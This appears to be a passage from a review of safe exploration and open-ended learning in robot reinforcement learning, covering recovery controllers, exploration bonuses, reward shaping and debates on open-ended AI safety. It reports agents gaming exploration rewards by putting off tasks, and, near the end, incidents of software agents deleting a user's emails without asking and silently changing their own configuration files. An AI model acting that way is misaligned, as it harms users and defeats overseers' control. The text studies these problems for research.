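A recovery controller takes over when the robot leaves a region that its designer considers safe, such as a range of heights and tilts close to normal standing. It returns the robot to that region, and the learning policy then resumes. This method requires a suitable region and a recovery controller that already works, but no model of the dangers.

Handovers between the policy and the recovery controller complicate learning. If a robot lurches sideways and the controller catches it, a standard algorithm may treat the catch as the policy's own action. Daneshmand and colleagues leave the controller's actions out of the main policy update but count their consequences when judging earlier actions. Separately, they train the policy to imitate the controller, but only when the controller brought the robot back to the safe region. This region starts small and grows during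 training.

They tested the method on three simulated bodies, with ten runs each. Training the recovery controllers also caused falls, which the last column includes.

| Simulated body | Falls without recovery | Falls with the method | Reduction | Reduction including the controller's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21 times |
| Four-legged "Ant" | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
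| Go1 robot | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is the fairer comparison for a single training run. The benefit grows if several robots or tasks share one controller.

The method does not guarantee a maximum number of falls, and how well it works depends heavily on the controller. In a separate check, the Ant's controller completed only 70 to 91 per cent of its recoveries, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the other two. The policy still learned well, largely because it did not imitate failed recoveries. But a two-legged walker with poor controllers fell about three times as often as it did with no controller, and it failed to learn the task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring a controller's success rate before training on the task begins.

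### Practising safety in simulation

A robot can learn to recover in a simulator, where falls do no damage. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues first train a safety policy there, starting it from many situations so that it learns to escape trouble. They then freeze it and train a second policy to reach a wide range of goals. The method assumes that the laws of movement are the same everywhere, so a drone that can steady itself in one place can do so in another.

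During the second phase, the agent uses the worst tenth of predicted outcomes to estimate how many steps the safety policy would need to return to a stable state. For a cart balancing a pole, the safety policy takes over if the estimate exceeds 70 steps and hands back control when the estimate falls below 30. It also takes over when the cart or pole gets too close to its limits.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues used simulation for the second phase too, so they have not tested transfer to a real machine. The cart's worst run had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and a simulated drone's worst run had 7 in a million. Some runs had none. These rates are low, but at the cart's worst rate, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake would still be only 58 per cent.

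The number of mistakes depended mostly on the quality of the first phase. With one of the four safety policies, the cart made no mistakes in any of its three exploration runs, while with the worst it made more than 25 in a run. With the best settings, all the cart's mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. In a typical failure, the networks' risk estimates had differed widely beforehand, so such differences might serve as an earlier warning. The method has no formal guarantee.

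### What caution costs

The cart reached about 70 per cent of its goals, compared with 98 per cent for an agent that ignored safety, and some goals were so close to the end of the track that the safety policy kept the cart away from them. When the safety policy took over at 30 steps instead of 70, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached very few goals. The drone reached almost as many goals on average with the safety policy as without it, so how much caution limits an agent depends on how close the useful places are to the dangerous ones.

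Caution can also stop exploration. About 23 per cent of the 425 trials with a continuously moving robot ended with the robot neither reaching its goal nor becoming unsafe. Shinde and colleagues reduced the safety margin slightly each time the robot ran out of places to investigate. The share of trials with neither outcome fell to less than 2 per cent and the success rate rose to 88.5 per cent, but the share of unsafe trials rose from 6.8 to 9.9 per cent.

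Exploration can teach a robot enough to work with a smaller safety margin. Wendl and colleagues point out that an agent that pursues only its task may never collect the data that would enlarge its safe region. They therefore add an intrinsic reward for visiting states where the world model is uncertain. Vignola and colleagues instead require each episode to pass through enough uncertain states, so the agent can pursue only its task whenever the task alone takes it through enough of them. On a simulated pendulum, their method found a good policy sooner than one that spent its first three or five episodes only on exploration.

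Both car methods divide learning into episodes that each start afresh, and on a real machine a person usually has to put the robot back. A robot that learns continuously for months would need another arrangement, and both papers leave this problem open.

A robot that changes its policy only in small, safe steps cannot discover some skills. Suppose a four-legged robot can safely stop in front of a gap or jump it at full speed, but would fall in at any speed in between. If it starts by stopping, it will never discover the jump. The proof by Vignola and colleagues therefore guarantees near-optimal performance only among policies that the robot can reach from its starting policies without passing through an unsafe one. A smaller safety margin sometimes connects two separate regions of safe policies. Otherwise, someone has to supply a starting policy from the region the robot cannot reach, for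 instance by training it in simulation. The robot that jumped a 46-centimetre gap learned to do so in simulation.

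## When exploration drives conflict with human purposes

A robot that never falls or breaks anything can still spend its time on things nobody wants. An exploration reward changes which behaviour brings the most reward, so an agent may put off its task even in safe surroundings. If an agent chooses its own goals, people also have to decide how much to steer what it learns.

### Putting off the task

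Suppose the arm receives a reward of 10 for putting the lid on the tin, which ends the episode. Until then, it receives an exploration reward of 0.2 per step for varied wandering, for up to 100 steps. An arm that closes the tin at once receives 10. One that wanders for 100 steps first receives 20 + 10 = 30, so without discounting it does better to postpone the task. Even an arm that runs out of time and never closes the tin receives 20.

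Discounting reduces the value of delayed rewards, but only a fairly low discount factor removes the problem here. With a factor of 0.99, wandering first is still worth 16.3. With 0.95 it is worth 4.0, so the arm closes the tin at once. But a factor of 0.95 also shrinks a reward 100 steps away to less than 1 per cent of its size, which makes long tasks hard to learn.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, measured this kind of "procrastinating" in a small grid world. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1, with at most 640 steps per episode. At each step, it also received a bonus of 0.02 divided by the number of times it had visited its current state in that episode. With a discount factor of 0.995, one step of delay reduces the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005, while staying on a new tile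 for a second step adds a bonus of 0.01. The trained agent took about 60 steps per episode, while other agents learned to finish in about 36. The bonus caused this delay, but without any bonus the agent hardly ever reached the goal.

Other tasks don't need a bonus. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared agents with and without a random network distillation bonus on 61 Atari games. The agents with the bonus had a 49 per cent chance of scoring higher. The bonus helped greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge* but hurt in *James Bond*.

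An exploration bonus can make an agent worse at its task. In one simple maze, a spot at the top gave a task reward at every step, while dots in a corridor at the bottom appeared in new places each episode and so kept looking new. The dots distracted the agent with the bonus, and it earned less task reward than an agent without the bonus.

### Fading bonuses and separate policies

The simplest remedy is to shrink the exploration bonus during training. With a discount factor of 0.99, the arm stops postponing its task once the bonus falls below 0.1 per step. Without discounting, even a tiny bonus makes delay worthwhile, so the bonus has to reach zero.

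It is hard to choose when to reduce the exploration bonus. In Chen and colleagues' Atari tests, a fading bonus generally did better than a constant one. But in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) steadily reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus neared zero and never recovered.

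Old bonuses can also keep influencing the agent after the weight changes. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a new weight affects only future rewards, while the agent's estimates of how good each action is still include bonuses it received earlier. The arm might therefore keep wandering for a while after wandering is no longer rewarded.

Separate policies avoid this mixing. One explores and collects experience, and the other learns from that experience using only the task reward. Chen and colleagues adapted one such method, in which a penalty kept the exploring policy close to the task policy. In games where a bonus usually helps, its average score was 1.5 on a scale based on ordinary task training, compared with 427 for a single policy trained on both rewards. The 427 figure is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 852), but even the lower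 bound is far above 1.5. The penalty may have restricted exploration too much. Without one, the policies can drift so far apart that the task policy learns only from the other policy's behaviour, and its own mistakes go uncorrected. Separation also protects only the final behaviour, since the robot still wanders while the exploring policy controls it.

Chen and colleagues had more success using two policies to adjust the weight. One policy is trained on both the task and exploration rewards, and the other on the task reward alone. If the first earns less task reward than the second, the method gives the task reward more weight. The method had a 65 per cent chance of outscoring ordinary task training. However, the best possible task score is unknown, so the method compares the first policy with whatever the task-only policy has learned so far. The gains were also less consistent when the researchers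 replaced random network distillation with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide learning, and it can go wrong without any novelty bonus. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for moving towards its goal. It rode in small circles, because each approach paid and moving away cost nothing. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping rewards of the following form avoid such problems:

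F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and the potential Φ is a score for how promising a state is. Suppose Φ is 2 far from the goal and 5 near it, and γ is 1. Approaching pays 3 and moving away costs 3, so a full circle earns nothing. Over an episode of N steps, all the terms cancel except

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does. If the designer also sets the final potential to zero, the total shaping reward is the same for every policy, so the best policy for the task remains the best.

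Novelty bonuses don't fit this form directly because they depend on what the agent has already experienced. Forbes and colleagues extended the proof to potentials Φ_t that depend on the agent's whole history. The best policies stay the same if, at every step t,

E[γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t] does not depend on the action a_t

Their basic method gives the bonus as usual, then subtracts all of it on the last step, adjusted for discounting. In the tin example without discounting, the arm that wanders first now gets 20 + 10 − 20 = 10, the same as one that closes the tin at once. With any discounting, closing the tin at once is better. The method requires a bonus that does not depend on the agent's later actions. Visit counts, random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module meet this condition, but empowerment generally does not.

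The grid-world experiments also tested taking back each bonus after a shorter delay. The shaped versions in this table subtract the average bonus first.

| Bonus | Average steps per episode after training |
|---|---|
| None | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 60.5 |
| Taken back at the end of the episode | 51.8 |
| Taken back ten steps later | 37.1 |
| Taken back one step later | 36.3 |

The theorem guarantees which policy is best, but the agent may still fail to find it. The agent that had its bonuses deducted at the end of the episode was still well short of the best policy when training stopped. When the researchers did not subtract the average bonus, two of the three shaped versions never learned the task.

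Long episodes make exploration bonuses harder to cancel. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 23,000. In the 2025 tests on *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents whose bonuses were all cancelled at the end of the episode never scored a point. Agents whose bonuses were each cancelled one step later scored significantly less than agents with an ordinary bonus.

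Forbes and colleagues therefore developed a method that corrects the exploration bonus only when it would change which actions look worthwhile. If the task reward alone makes an action look worse than the agent's usual behaviour, the method lowers the bonus until the action no longer looks attractive. It raises the bonus when a good action would otherwise look bad. A version that phased in these corrections scored significantly higher than the ordinary bonus over 20 runs. The method's guarantee relies on accurate estimates of future rewards, which an agent lacks early in training.

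Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to taking back bonuses at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned stays useful afterwards. They prove that shaping eventually leaves the best policy almost unchanged if the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training. In one example, an agent has 100 levers, only one of which gives a task reward, and the potential is the number of different levers it has tried. Once that number stops rising, the shaping reward is the same whichever lever the agent pulls. In their test, this shaping reward led the agent to try more levers and still settle on the one with the task reward, while an agent rewarded for varied pulls kept switching away from it.

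They found a similar difference with a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. When the car earned a reward for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would end the episode. A potential based on the greatest distance so far helped it reach the goal sooner. But the guarantee applies only once the potential has almost stopped rising, which suits a fixed task better than open-ended learning.

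### Creativity against control

All these remedies protect a task reward that someone has specified. An agent that chooses its own goals may have no such reward, so its designer can only indirectly influence what it learns.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that creativity and control are in tension. It distinguishes what the designer wants, what the learning process rewards and what the resulting agents come to pursue. A designer might want a useful household robot and reward it for producing new effects on objects. The robot might come to favour knocking things over, because that often produced new effects. In ordinary training, the reward usually expresses the designer's aim directly, whereas in an open-ended system it is more of a guess about what conditions will eventually produce something valuable.

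Biological evolution shows why a mismatch between what a process selects for and what the resulting agents want is not always bad. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, but people developed desires they can satisfy while using birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value, including justice and intellectual life, came from pursuing more than reproduction. Tighter control might have prevented this. They also compare a research community that shares everything with one run by a central agency. The open community would probably discover more, but its discoveries might include weapons.

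The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and mainly propose experiments. One is to copy an open-ended program partway through a run, continue each copy with different random numbers and see how far the results diverge. Another is to look for as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

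How much human control reduces an agent's creativity probably depends on what people restrict. Forbidding a robot arm to throw glass removes few useful skills, but if the arm may practise only approved tasks, its learning is no longer open-ended.

### Safety before deployment

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make a stronger argument. They adopt the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues, which requires novelty and learnability. Let A be something the system produces, such as a new skill, and h(A) the harm it would do. Given what an observer knows at time t, written M_t, the estimated risk is

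R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

An inspector might approve a robot arm's first 50 skills because each has an acceptably low risk. The next skill it learns might be throwing heavy objects, which the earlier inspections did not cover. Sheth and colleagues conclude that testing has to continue after approval as the system changes.

That conclusion is sound, but novelty makes later skills harder to predict, not necessarily more harmful. A robot arm could invent new block patterns forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a conflict with human values. Learnability also helps the inspectors, since people who keep watching the system should get better at predicting it.

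The paper also claims that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. It supports this with examples rather than measurements. Exploration can also make a robot safer by showing it which movements are dangerous, so the trade-off is not always so strict.

The proposed safeguards include simple monitors that refer doubtful cases to more capable ones, limits on how much each new product may differ from earlier ones, and rules that the system must never break. Sheth and colleagues would allow more freedom in art and games than in robotics, where failures may be irreversible.

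They also answer people who see open-endedness as good for safety. Against the view that cooperation will emerge by itself when many agents interact, they argue that cooperation in controlled tests may not last elsewhere. They accept that open-ended search makes other AI systems more robust by finding their weaknesses, but argue that the same search can produce new failures. They answer the objection that caution could delay valuable discoveries by saying that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad restrictions.

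Hughes and colleagues, who consider open-endedness essential for superhuman AI, had already called for safety and open-endedness to develop together. They regard solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for a system worth building. The two groups disagree mainly about timing. Sheth and colleagues want people to address the risks before further development, but Hughes and colleagues point out that the solutions may depend on how the system works. If so, researchers may have to build limited versions to find out which safeguards they need.

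### Demonstrated and predicted failures

Researchers have demonstrated these delays and distractions only in games and simulations. Sheth and colleagues also cite incidents outside the laboratory, but these involved software agents that were not seeking novelty. One agent began deleting a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. Another reportedly changed its own configuration file every night for two weeks before anyone noticed that its behaviour had changed. These cases show that an agent can lose or alter its instructions during a long run, and the same could happen to a robot.

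The harms described for household robots are still predictions. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*, suggests that a curious robot might search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. None of these works documents harm to people or property by a physical robot driven by novelty or surprise. This is only weak reassurance, because researchers have tried few such robots outside laboratories.

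### Giving the robot a purpose

Baldassarre and colleagues propose that people give a robot a purpose to guide the goals it forms for itself. A purpose is what a designer or user wants, such as having fruit sorted into containers. The robot's internal version of the purpose is called a desire. A desire that the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged or not hurting people, is called a need, and one that the robot learns from a user is called a mission.

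A desire does not depend on a particular place. In one kitchen, sorting fruit might mean putting bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case; in another, it might mean apples in a pot and pears on a plate. The robot has to work out these specific goals itself. Its mission matches the user's purpose if the same states of the world satisfy both.

Users who give a robot the same purpose, such as sorting fruit, can want different things from it. One may be satisfied if it finds a single good way to sort the fruit. Another may want it to master every acceptable arrangement, because the exact request will come later. For the second user, the robot's score is its average competence over all acceptable arrangements, so if it can reliably produce four out of ten and none of the others, it scores 0.4.

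The robot also has to choose between desires. With a strict ranking, it would satisfy safety needs before anything else. With more flexible weights, it could trade its desires off against each other.

The paper illustrates the framework with an imagined robot whose user asks it to visit people during the day. The request does not discourage visits at night, so the user adds a penalty of 10 for those and a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night. A robot that does both in one night then scores −9. Users might correct a robot's purpose this way after watching it, but a correction comes too late if the first mistake is serious. Making a robot's mission match what its user meant remains an open problem, partly because ordinary language is ambiguous.

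Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested part of the idea on a simulated arm with three cubes and two boxes. The system converts a spoken purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects", into text. A vision program lists the objects on the table, and a language model picks out those relevant to that purpose. The arm then starts practising near one of them. Its reward combines disagreement among world models with bonuses for bringing the gripper within 15 centimetres of the object and for lifting the object at least 5 centimetres.

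The researchers tested the arm on 24 goals, which it received as images. When given a purpose, the arm did better on goals involving the chosen cube than two systems that explored without one. It also learned to pick up the cube and place it in a box, which the other systems had not begun to learn. It did somewhat worse with the other cubes. The researchers did only three training runs for each purpose, and the test did not separate the benefit of the purpose from that of the added rewards for approaching and lifting.

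The test supports the claim that a purpose can make exploration more useful to people. It had no fragile objects, private belongings or forbidden places, so it did not test whether a purpose can stop a robot from doing what people don't want. Cartoni and colleagues leave tests on physical robots, and purposes that change with a user's needs, to future work.
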